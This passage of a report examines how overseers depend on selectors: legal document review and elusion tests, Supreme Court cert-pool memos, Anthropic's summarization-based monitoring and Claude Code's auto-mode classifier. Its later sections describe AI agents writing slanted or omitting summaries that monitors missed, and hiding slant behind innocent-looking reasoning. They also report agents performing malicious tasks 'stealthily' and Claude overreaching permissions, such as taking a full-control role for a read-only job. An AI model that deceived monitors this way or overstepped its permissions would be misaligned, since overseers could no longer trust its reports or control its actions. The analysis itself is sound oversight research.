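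The overseer here is the opponent, who wants to find evidence of wrongdoing but sees only what the company hands over. The selector is the company, with its lawyers and software, and it may lose the case if it selects thoroughly. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) explains that the federal rules therefore require a "reasonable inquiry". The inquiry need not be exhaustive, and a party risks sanctions only if it withholds relevant documents intentionally or negligently.

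### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Lawyers can miss most of the relevant documents even when they want to find them all. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers and two paralegals preparing the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. They used IBM software that could search for any combination of words in a database of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers needed this material for their own case, so they had no motive to miss anything. They insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request.

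The lawyers wrote 51 requests. For each one, a paralegal ran searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyer could ask for more searches, and most requests took several rounds. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They chose parts of the unretrieved documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones and drew random samples from those parts. Sampling from all the unretrieved documents would have required a very large sample, because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that these weren't ordinary search results.

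The searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured. They used the other 11 requests to check their method. The true figure may be lower, because the parts of the database they didn't sample may have held more relevant documents.

The lawyers were astonished by how much the searches had missed. On average, 79% of the documents in their search results were relevant, and they didn't see the documents outside those results. It is unclear whether better searchers would have helped. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

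The searches failed because people use different words for the same thing. One request concerned an accident. Employees who criticised it called it an "accident", but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "accident" was therefore likely to miss some of the people with the most to hide, even if they had never thought about search software. For another request, Blair and Maron searched the database for a device called "trap correction" and found four other names for it, including "wire warp" and "air truck". They gave up after a 40-hour week, with no reason to think they had found all the names.

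### How technology-assisted review works

From about 2010, lawyers began to supplement keyword searches with machine learning, under the name *technology-assisted review*. Guha and colleagues describe the basic process:

1. Lawyers read a *seed set* of documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. A model learns from these decisions.
3. The model gives every other document a score for how closely it resembles the relevant ones.
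4. The lawyers choose a threshold, such as 80%, and read or hand over everything that scores higher.

In a later version, *continuous active learning*, the model shows the lawyers the highest-scoring documents, learns from their decisions, and ranks the remaining documents again, repeating this throughout the review. Early batches are full of relevant documents, and later ones have fewer and fewer. The lawyers must decide when to stop, and Guha and colleagues cite a comparison with popcorn, which is ready when the pops slow down. Once they stop, the lawyers treat every unread document as irrelevant.

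If only ten of the latest 1,000 documents were relevant, reviewers would have to read about 100 documents to find each further relevant one, and most courts would probably accept a decision to stop. But finds can also slow down because the model has run out of one kind of relevant document while other kinds remain. A model that has learned from formal reports may give a low score to a chat message about the same accident. Guha and colleagues give the example of a seed set with no emails from a particular mailing list, from which the model may never learn to recognise that list's relevant emails. Continuous learning does not fully solve the problem.

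In 2011, Grossman and Cormack reported that two methods of technology-assisted review, one using hand-written rules and the other machine learning, were more effective than having people read every document. The data came from a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, of which typically 0.6% were relevant to a given topic. Depending on the topic, results ranged from 69% recall with 88% precision to 87% recall with 67% precision. Judges began to approve technology-assisted review soon afterwards, partly because of this study.

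Some lawyers were unconvinced. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Against the Machines*, argued that human attorneys were still superior.

### When a language model reads the documents

Six years later, Keeling led a test in which the human team did worse. Redgrave LLP, a law firm, took about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry and set a deliberately difficult standard of relevance. A document that merely mentioned opioids or sales did not count as relevant. In one review, a large language model called Relativity aiR judged each document against written instructions. In the other, older active-learning software ranked the documents for a 24-person team, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*.

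A legal expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. Measured against the expert's decisions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, the results were:

| | Language model | Human team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

In other words, the language model found 64 of the 73 and the team found 47.

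Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two reviews did different jobs, because the human team could reject documents the older software picked but nobody could reject the language model's picks. If the team had checked those too, the language model's recall would have been 59.5%. Without the team's rejections, the older software's recall would have been 97.2%.

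That last number is less impressive than it looks, because the software had shown the team 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A company that handed over everything the software picked would hand over about three quarters of the archive. The language model reached 88% by picking about 10,000 documents, an estimate based on its recall and precision.

Cormack and Grossman also report that a cheap older method, trained on only 2,000 of the team's decisions, did about as well as the language model. They developed that method, so they have a stake in the comparison. The test covers a single case. The opioid lawsuits were widely publicised, so a language model may do worse on an obscure dispute.

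Their reanalysis also makes it possible to work out where the human review lost relevant documents. The older software had shown the team about 71 of the 73 relevant documents, and the team rejected about 24 of them. The software had ranked the other two or so too low to be read.

Some of those 24 rejections may have been reasonable. The expert in turn rejected 61% of the documents the team had called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite older studies in which two groups of professional reviewers agreed on only 16–35% of the documents that at least one group had marked relevant. A recall figure therefore depends on who judges relevance, and in a lawsuit that is usually the side handing over the documents.

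### The elusion test

Lawyers estimate what a review missed by drawing a random sample from the documents they are not going to hand over and counting the relevant ones. This is an *elusion test*, and the share of relevant documents among all those not handed over is the *elusion rate*.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. It hands over 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant. Its lawyers read a random sample of 2,000 of the other 900,000 and find 20 relevant ones:

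- The elusion rate is 20 / 2,000, or 1%.
- The company missed about 1% of 900,000, or 9,000 relevant documents.
- Recall is about 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000), or 90%.

Another sample might have contained 15 or 26 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is about 0.6% to 1.5%, which corresponds to between 5,500 and 13,900 missed documents and a recall between 85% and 94%.

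The elusion rate may be above zero even if the sample contains no relevant documents. If the rate is p, the chance of drawing n documents with no relevant ones among them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n, so a clean sample gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3 / n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a clean sample of 2,000, the limit is 0.15%, or 1,350 of the 900,000 documents.

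Whether 1,350 missed documents is a lot depends on how many the company found:

| Relevant documents handed over | Relevant documents in the sample of 2,000 | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20 | 5,500–13,900 | 85–94% |
| 80,000 | 0 | at most 1,350 | at least 98% |
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 1,350 | at least 43% |

In the bottom row, the company has a perfect test result and may still have missed more relevant documents than it handed over.

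Something similar happened in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute in which Favro, the court's special master, had to decide in a 2023 order whether Deal Genius should search further. Deal Genius had handed over 54 emails. It found two more relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 from the remainder, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That was well below the benchmarks, such as 2%, under which parties sometimes agree to stop searching. But the remainder held 662,502 documents, so 0.08% meant about 530 relevant ones, and anything from 70 to 2,000 would fit the sample. Deal Genius could have met a 2% benchmark and still missed 13,000.

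O2COOL then proposed one more search, for emails about neck fans that named either of two people. It returned 28 documents, all relevant. Favro thought it significant that none of the 28 had been in the sample, although a sample of 0.4% of the documents would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten. The special master ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another O2COOL search, which had turned up 18 new documents.

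Reading 2,397 random documents turned up two relevant ones, while a single search for O2COOL by someone who knew which names mattered turned up 28. TD Bank's regulators and Meta's users had no comparable way to search what the software had passed over. The random sample was still useful because it showed that hundreds more documents were probably missing, which O2COOL's search could not show.

### Which documents the sample leaves out

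An elusion test gives no information about documents outside the set it samples. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, describes two versions. "Elusion Only" samples the low-ranked documents that nobody has read. "Elusion with Recall" samples all documents, including those that reviewers have already accepted or rejected.

In the Redgrave test, the first version could have detected only about two of the 26 misses, because reviewers had read and rejected the other 24. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the remainder can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the accepted and rejected documents too. It would help if the people judging the sample didn't know which group each document came from, as in Blair and Maron's study.

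Companies also often run a keyword search first and give the software only the documents that match. If the elusion sample comes only from those documents, the test can't detect relevant documents the keywords missed. This is the same kind of gap as TD Bank's unmonitored payments. The company could sample from everything it collected, including the documents the search excluded, but it would need a larger sample because relevant documents would be rarer.

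### What the other side can find out

An opponent who wants to know how the documents were selected can negotiate a written protocol at the start of the case or, if that fails, go to the judge. Grossman noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* in 2021 that no organisation certified either the tools or the tests, so the parties have had to settle much themselves. Government agencies have more leverage. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission include requirements for technology-assisted review in their model document requests for merger investigations, and Relativity notes that regulators often ask for a recall estimate.

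Parties repeatedly dispute how the software was trained, the use of keyword searches before the AI review, the point at which the review stopped, and access to the test results. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, the plaintiffs, who alleged that an affordable housing programme discriminated against minority applicants, argued that the city had trained its software badly. The judge disagreed, but examined the process privately and ordered the city to disclose more about the training.

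Language models have changed the technology faster than the rules. In January 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no court had yet approved generative AI for decisions on relevance. Six months later, LinkedIn got its way in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by paying subscribers. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI making the final decision on relevance. (As a judge, Peck had written the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, in 2012.)

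LinkedIn disclosed that it would narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and then use Relativity aiR to decide which documents were relevant, with people checking samples from each category. The AI was to review 204,444 documents. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* reports that the subscribers objected to the keyword searches rather than the AI, saying the searches would remove relevant documents before they reached the AI. The subscribers also asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.

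The judge refused both requests. The subscribers had not shown that any particular keyword search was deficient, and running the AI on several terabytes of files would have been expensive. Courts are also reluctant to allow "discovery on discovery", or demands to know how the other side searched, unless the party asking can show a specific gap in what it received. The judge did order the two sides to discuss the keywords.

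Without this rule, parties could spend years arguing about searches instead of the case. But the rule also makes the overseer's job difficult. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the side holding the documents can measure elusion, while the other side must show a gap before it may see the measurement. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want these numbers to write them into the protocol before discovery begins. This is probably the best available remedy, because neither side yet knows what the result will be.

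A party that relies on an expert witness has to disclose more. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order requiring the Conservation Law Foundation, which is suing over a fuel terminal, to disclose the AI prompts its expert's team used. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes how the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose which documents the expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, would review. Oreskes testified to using "AI as a sieve". The rules require an expert to disclose the basis for their opinions, and the judge held that the prompts were part of that basis.

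But the foundation had told its opponents in 2025 that it had not stored any experimental prompts, and Minerva26 reports that nobody kept a complete record. For anyone to check a selector later, its operators have to save the instructions, including discarded versions, as they work.

### Good recall without the important documents

Recall counts every relevant document equally. In the example with 1,000,000 documents, suppose that ten emails prove the opponent's case and the company misses all ten. They change its recall by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The sample of 2,000 has a 2% chance of including even one of them. (Very rare items are a general weakness of random samples.)

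A review can also miss nearly all the documents on one subject while its overall recall stays high. Suppose that 85,000 of the 89,000 relevant documents are about prices and 4,000 are about a safety defect. The company finds 79,900 of the price documents and 100 of the safety ones. Its overall recall is still about 90%, but its recall on safety is 2.5%. Guha and colleagues warn that this can happen when a company uses one model for several requests, because the more common subject dominates what the model learns. They recommend better measures than a single total. A separate estimate for each request would reveal the problem here if the sample for the safety request was large enough.

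This can all happen without bad intent, but a company that would rather not find the safety documents can also cause it by reading the request narrowly. If its own lawyers also judge the elusion sample, they will apply the same narrow reading and count few misses.

Handing over too much can also hide things. In 2021, families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting complained that the gunmaker Remington had promised thousands of relevant documents, then sent over 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 images of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. Irrelevant files do not lower recall, so a company could send an opponent huge numbers of them and still report high recall, and the opponent would then need its own selector to find the relevant ones.

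Guha and colleagues think that abuse is possible but narrower than many lawyers fear. Most of the technical tricks require deliberate misconduct, which courts can already punish, and opponents can question witnesses about missing documents. This is reassuring only if courts learn of the misconduct. Guha and colleagues note that sanctions are rare, perhaps because nobody can reliably measure whether a party has complied.

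Opponents can sometimes find a gap without access to the other side's files, because copies of emails exist elsewhere. If a supplier's records contain a reply to an email that the company never handed over, the opponent can point to a specific deficiency, which LinkedIn's subscribers could not do.

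## Summaries that stand in for the full record

Many overseers get only a summary written by someone who has read the record for them, whereas opponents in a lawsuit can at least read the documents the other side hands over. Researchers have closely studied reliance on summaries at the US Supreme Court, where most justices have used clerks' memos since the 1970s to get through thousands of appeals a year.

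### One clerk reads for seven justices

The Supreme Court can refuse almost any case. The losing side in a lower court asks the justices to take its case by filing a petition for certiorari. In the term that began in October 2022, the Court received 4,159 petitions. It hears 60 or 70 cases a year, so between 1% and 2% of petitioners succeed.

Until 1972, each justice's office reviewed every petition separately. Palmer (2001), in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"*, recounts that the caseload had passed 4,000 by then, and five of the nine justices decided to share the work among their clerks. (Justice Lewis Powell usually gets the credit for this "cert pool", though Chief Justice Warren Burger claimed it too.)

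Seven Supreme Court justices now share clerks' memos on petitions, according to SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10*. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo that summarizes the case and both sides' arguments and recommends whether the Court should take it. The memo goes to all seven offices, where other clerks may add comments. Any justice can then put the case on a "discuss list" for the next conference, and four votes are enough to take it. If no justice lists a petition, it goes on the "dead list" and the Court refuses it without a vote.

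The pool greatly reduces each clerk's workload. Each justice has about four clerks, so a clerk in the pool handles roughly 150 petitions a year, while a clerk in an office outside the pool has to handle more than 1,000.

Some justices have accepted that burden. Four declined to join the pool in 1972, and from about 1990 to 2008 John Paul Stevens was the only justice outside it. Stevens thought that clerks recommended refusal to be safe, and he blamed the pool for the falling number of cases the Court heard. Samuel Alito left the pool in 2008 without giving a reason. *A Second Justice Opts Out of a Longtime Custom* (Liptak, 2008) reports that Alito had earlier denied that the pool was shrinking the docket. Neil Gorsuch had written pool memos as a clerk but stayed out of the pool when he became a justice in 2017, according to *Gorsuch, in Sign of Independence, Is Out of Supreme Court’s Clerical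 Pool*.

### Why clerks recommend refusal

A clerk who wrongly recommends taking a case may have the mistake exposed publicly. In 2001 the justices took a case about affirmative action on a pool clerk's recommendation, heard full argument, and then dismissed it because the challenger had left out a necessary step. In ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*, a former clerk recalls assuming that the memo's author was embarrassed. Usually nothing happens when a clerk wrongly recommends refusing a case. The clerk therefore has a personal stake in the recommendation even without caring who wins the lawsuit.

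Law professor David Stras read every pool memo from four terms in Justice Harry Blackmun's papers. ABA Journal reports that clerks recommended taking about 2.5% of cases in the 1984 and 1985 terms and 1.4% in the 1991 and 1992 terms. The Court consistently took more cases than the clerks recommended.

New clerks seem especially cautious. They start in July with a few days' training and write most of the memos for a single conference in September, where the justices rule on more than 1,800 petitions. *Seasonal Affective Disorder* (2015) compared similar petitions from 1987 to 1993 and found that clerks were 36% less likely to recommend taking a case in these early memos. It estimates that this made summer petitions 16% less likely to succeed.

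This is better evidence of influence than agreement between memos and decisions, because the month a petition arrives has no bearing on its merits. But the matching may have missed differences between the petitions, and justices who face 1,800 of them at once may be less willing to grant them, whatever the memos recommend.

### How much the memo matters

The figures from Stras and Palmer for the 1984 and 1985 terms can be combined. They come from different justices' papers, so the result is only approximate:

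| Memo's recommendation | Petitions | Cases the Court took | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the case | 218 | 151 | 69% |
| Refuse it | about 7,700 | 71 | about 1% |

The Supreme Court was far more likely to hear a case when a clerk's memo favoured it, but clerks and justices look for the same things, such as lower courts that disagree about a law. SCOTUSblog's *The Supreme Court's Gatekeepers*, in which Stras summarizes the research, therefore describes the link between recommendations and outcomes as a correlation.

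Stras also found that clerks and justices agreed on more than 98% of petitions, but the Court refuses almost every petition. In the 1991 term it received roughly 5,500 petitions and issued 116 opinions, so a clerk who recommended refusing every petition would have agreed with the justices about 98% of the time.

Palmer doubts that the memos had much influence. Of the cases the Court took in those two terms, the memo had recommended taking 51% and refusing 24%. For most of the rest, it had recommended some other step, such as asking the other side to respond. Palmer concludes that the memos served mainly as summaries and that the justices still made the selection. The 71 cases in the second row of the table do show that the Court could take a case even when the memo recommended refusing it.

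Palmer used Powell's papers, but Powell had destroyed the files on refused petitions. Palmer could therefore study only cases that the Court took, and acknowledges that the picture is incomplete. If a memo made an important case look dull and the justices refused it, the evidence was in the destroyed files.

Justices seem to consider who wrote a memo. Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014) found in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* that justices were more likely to follow a recommendation to take a case if the clerk worked for an ideologically similar justice. This suggests some healthy scepticism, but the study covered only petitions on the discuss list, which a justice had already noticed. The petitions most at risk from a poor summary are on the dead list, which the study left out.

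### Reading the petition itself

Former clerks told Todd Peppers, a scholar of the Court whom Liptak cites, that some justices worried about the quality and honesty of the pool memos. Those justices had their own clerks review the memos and occasionally write new ones. One pool clerk in the 1990s got a reputation for careless or less than forthcoming memos, and many justices asked their own clerks to recheck the cases.

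Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who stayed in the pool, promised to "do the homework required" whenever a case might be worth taking. This protects a justice against a memo that oversells a case, but it helps much less when a memo undersells one, because the justice may never suspect that the case deserves a closer look. To catch those cases, the Court depends more on the clerks outside the pool, who read every petition without relying on the pool's memo.

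People outside the Court can't check recent memos, which stay secret until a justice's papers become public, usually years after the justice retires or dies. In *Certiorari Transparency*, Klein and Smith (2026) propose that the Court publish the memos and the justices' votes after it refuses or decides a case. They admit the Court may be unlikely to agree.

Publishing the memos would let petitioners check them. Petitioners know their own cases best and would quickly notice if a clerk had left out the main argument. The check would come too late for that petition, but a clerk who expects the losing side to read the memo has a reason to be careful about refusals too.

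### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

In October 2024 the AI company Anthropic began letting customers use its Claude models to operate computers. Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A customer who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't tell the two apart.

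Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic dealt with this:

1. A language model reads one interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and include images. The model writes an *interaction summary* of a few hundred tokens, which covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.
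2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. It breaks down the types of activity, analyses possible harm, and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. It must flag obviously harmful use even if the instructions don't mention it.
4. Staff use these levels to decide what to review. If a reviewer agrees that a usage summary suggests a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts. They can then warn or ban the user.

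Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. A first round of summarization might reduce these 30 million tokens to 90,000, and a second might reduce those to a single page of 600. A reviewer can read that page in two minutes, but it has only one token for every 50,000 in the record.

The method found things that a fixed list would have missed, such as attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour it found was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

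### What the quality check covered

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of interactions, some from real customers and some from internal tests, with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful.

Sumers and colleagues don't give the number of summaries. If the team read 100 and found two incomplete, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 7%. If they read 1,000 and found 20 incomplete, the range would be 1.2% to 3.1%.

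Even an exact figure of 98% would not show which summaries were incomplete. Out of a million summaries, 20,000 would be incomplete. If 200 of the million interactions are harmful, as in the example at the start of this report, all 200 could be among them. That is unlikely if omissions are random, but someone who hides a harmful request in a long and boring document is trying to make the summary leave it out. The team would need to measure completeness separately for interactions known to be harmful.

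The percentages also apply only to the first step. Usage summaries are harder to grade because they draw broader conclusions, so the team checked them during its reviews. Reviewers read the usage summary first and opened the originals if it suggested a violation. They could then clear a user who had done nothing wrong, but this procedure gave nobody a reason to open the originals when a summary wrongly made a user look harmless.

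Sumers and colleagues report that usage summaries were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They also measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against the reviewers' judgments, and adjusted the instructions to improve both. But when a user's summary looked harmless, the reviewer based the judgment on that same summary, so verification bias affects this comparison too.

Anthropic did not read more because human review of unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and there are far too many of them to read in full. The company also kept its traditional classifiers, which score individual interactions and might catch a harmful request that a summary omits. These classifiers would help less with a click farm, because each click looks harmless.

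### A test on harmful tasks

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested hierarchical summarization in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave AI agents 52 malicious tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling its firewall or stealing passwords, and had a monitor judge each run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both agent and monitor, the monitor caught 75% of the tasks when it judged the run step by step. Summarizing first raised this by 3.9 percentage points, or two tasks out of 52. A later revision of the study reports gains of up to 13%, with more improvement for a stronger monitor.

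The test counts only the share of malicious tasks that the monitor caught. A monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the gain may have come with more false alarms. But the test probably understates the method's value, because each run was a single task of at most 15 steps, and Anthropic designed hierarchical summarization to find patterns across hundreds of interactions.

### Invented, omitted and slanted

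A summary can mislead by adding something false, leaving something out, or describing true facts too favourably. In a small informal experiment, one AI agent wrote deceptive summaries of each kind and an AI detector tried to spot them. The detector caught invented facts in 4 of 10 attempts without the source text and in all 10 with it. It caught omissions in 5 of 10 attempts without the source, which is no better than chance.

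Having the source did not help the detector catch slant, which it missed in all 10 attempts. If a trial had three serious side effects, a summary that reports "three" and one that reports "only three" both match the source. Whether "only" is fair depends on how many side effects one would expect.

The experiment used only two texts and no human participants. The ten attempts were repeated runs, so they mostly measure how consistent the detector was. The percentages are weak evidence, but slant is plausibly harder to detect than invention because there is no false statement to find.

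### When the agent describes its own work

An agent often describes its own work, either in a final report or in the reasoning it writes along the way. The overseer then relies on the agent under review for an account of what it did.

Tian and colleagues scored their agents by inspecting the computer instead of relying on the agents' own reports. After an agent sent "DONE" to signal that it believed it had finished, a program checked the result, for instance by querying the operating system to see whether the firewall was off. Similarly, a company can rerun the tests when an agent reports passing them all. It is harder to check a report that the agent read a contract carefully and found nothing unusual.

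Monitors usually caught a larger share of malicious tasks when they could read the agents' written reasoning. This was true in 31 of the 36 pairings of nine agents with four monitors. In one task, an agent copied a user's pictures to another folder. The monitor took this for ordinary file management when it saw only the commands. In its reasoning, the agent repeated that it was supposed to do this "stealthily", and the monitor flagged the task when it could read that reasoning.

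Some of that improvement has other causes. Monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the original instruction, which often made the malicious purpose obvious. The comparison without reasoning left out tasks the agent had refused immediately, so the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

More context also misled a monitor at least once, even though the agent it was monitoring had not tried to deceive anyone. The agent was told to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. It installed a program that strains the processor, ran it, and forced a shutdown. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged them as harmful, but one that also saw the agent's reasoning judged essentially the same commands to be a legitimate stress test.

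In the small experiment on deceptive summaries, a detector that could read an agent's honest reasoning caught slant in all 10 attempts. When the agent wrote innocent-looking reasoning to hide the slant, the detector caught none of the attempts on one text and 7 to 9 out of 10 on the other. An agent's admission in its reasoning is therefore useful evidence of slant, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

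### Making a summary checkable

Citations are the easiest improvement. If a usage summary describes a customer as a software tester and cites four interactions, a reviewer can open them and check the description. This protects against made-up claims, and somewhat against slanted ones. But the model chooses which interactions to cite, and it can't cite one it overlooked. Adding a few randomly chosen interactions would let the reviewer see some that the model did not select.

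A summary can also list what it leaves out. For example, it might say that the user had 312 interactions and that it covers 290 of them, because the other 22 were images the model could not read. The reviewer can then check those 22 if they seem important. Software should do the counting, because a model that overlooked an interaction will also leave it out of its own list. If the summary uses a fixed set of headings, the reviewer can also treat an empty section as a warning.

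The clerks of Alito and Gorsuch provide something close to a second independent summary because they start from the petition rather than the pool memo. Either justice can put a case on the discuss list even if the pool's clerk recommended refusal. For AI summaries, a second model should likewise read the original record without seeing the first summary, and it should be a different kind of model, since similar ones tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewer could then read only the cases where the two summaries disagree about something important, although this would miss anything both left out.

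To find those shared omissions, someone has to read randomly chosen originals, including those with harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's reviewers have already read random prompts, but only after a usage summary aroused suspicion. Suppose they also read the full records of 300 randomly chosen users whose summaries looked harmless, and found no violations. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that at most 1% of such users were violating the rules. Among a million such users, up to 10,000 could still be violators, but this would be the first estimate that didn't depend on the summaries.

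The privacy objection applies to this sample too, since most of the 300 users would have done nothing wrong. The company could ask customers for permission, but people breaking the rules would probably decline. A small sample under strict access controls seems a better compromise, with reviewers seeing the conversations but not the customers' names.

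## Coding agents that decide which actions need a human

Unlike a summary, which reaches an overseer after the work is done, a permission prompt lets the overseer refuse an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally needed the user's approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

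This is a thorough check if the user reads the prompts, but it prevents users from leaving the agent to do a large task unattended. Impatient users could approve whole classes of commands in advance, or turn off the prompts with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, takes over most of the user's decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the procedure:

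1. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason, then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

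In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the files and web pages that the agent has read, so if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that name in a list or made it up.

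Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the user gets permission prompts again. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't change these limits, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users also get a notice of each ordinary block and can open a list of recent ones. They have to read the session record to find out what the classifier let through.

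Before the launch, Anthropic tried the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and on 52 real ones in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. TD Bank made a similar trade when it limited its alerts, but it mostly didn't measure what it missed. Anthropic measured its miss rate on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Each was an action that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

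In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not permitted Claude to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

### From a trial to the default

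Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a trial for customers on its Team plan. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) did not trust AI to protect against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, because its answers can vary. He preferred a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment with fixed limits on which files and websites an agent can reach.

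OpenAI released something similar for its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it said that most of its Claude apps would follow within a week on the same plans. According to the documentation, auto mode is now the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with a few exceptions, such as organisations under US health privacy rules. Users can switch back to manual approval with a few keystrokes.

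### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change largely with an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands.

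The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time and the classifier blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic also published how often only one of them objected, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both human approval and the classifier, and stopped a command if either rejected it, would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. People who approve prompts the way these testers did would add almost nothing to the classifier.

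Human reviewers could even reduce the number of dangerous commands stopped if they had the last word. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier, and had approved the same commands as before, only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped. Meta's cross-check programme had this weakness, since each further reviewer could cancel a flag but not add one. Auto mode also lets users approve an action that the classifier has blocked. But those users know about the block, which gives them a reason to look twice, and the testers had no such warning. With one, they would probably have refused more often, though the experiment can't show how much more.

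### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people who have approved many requests stop paying attention to the next one. The experiment offers some direct evidence of it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer became less reliable with each review because Turan had assumed so, and here real people apparently did too. (The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers to begin with, which would explain part of the drop.)

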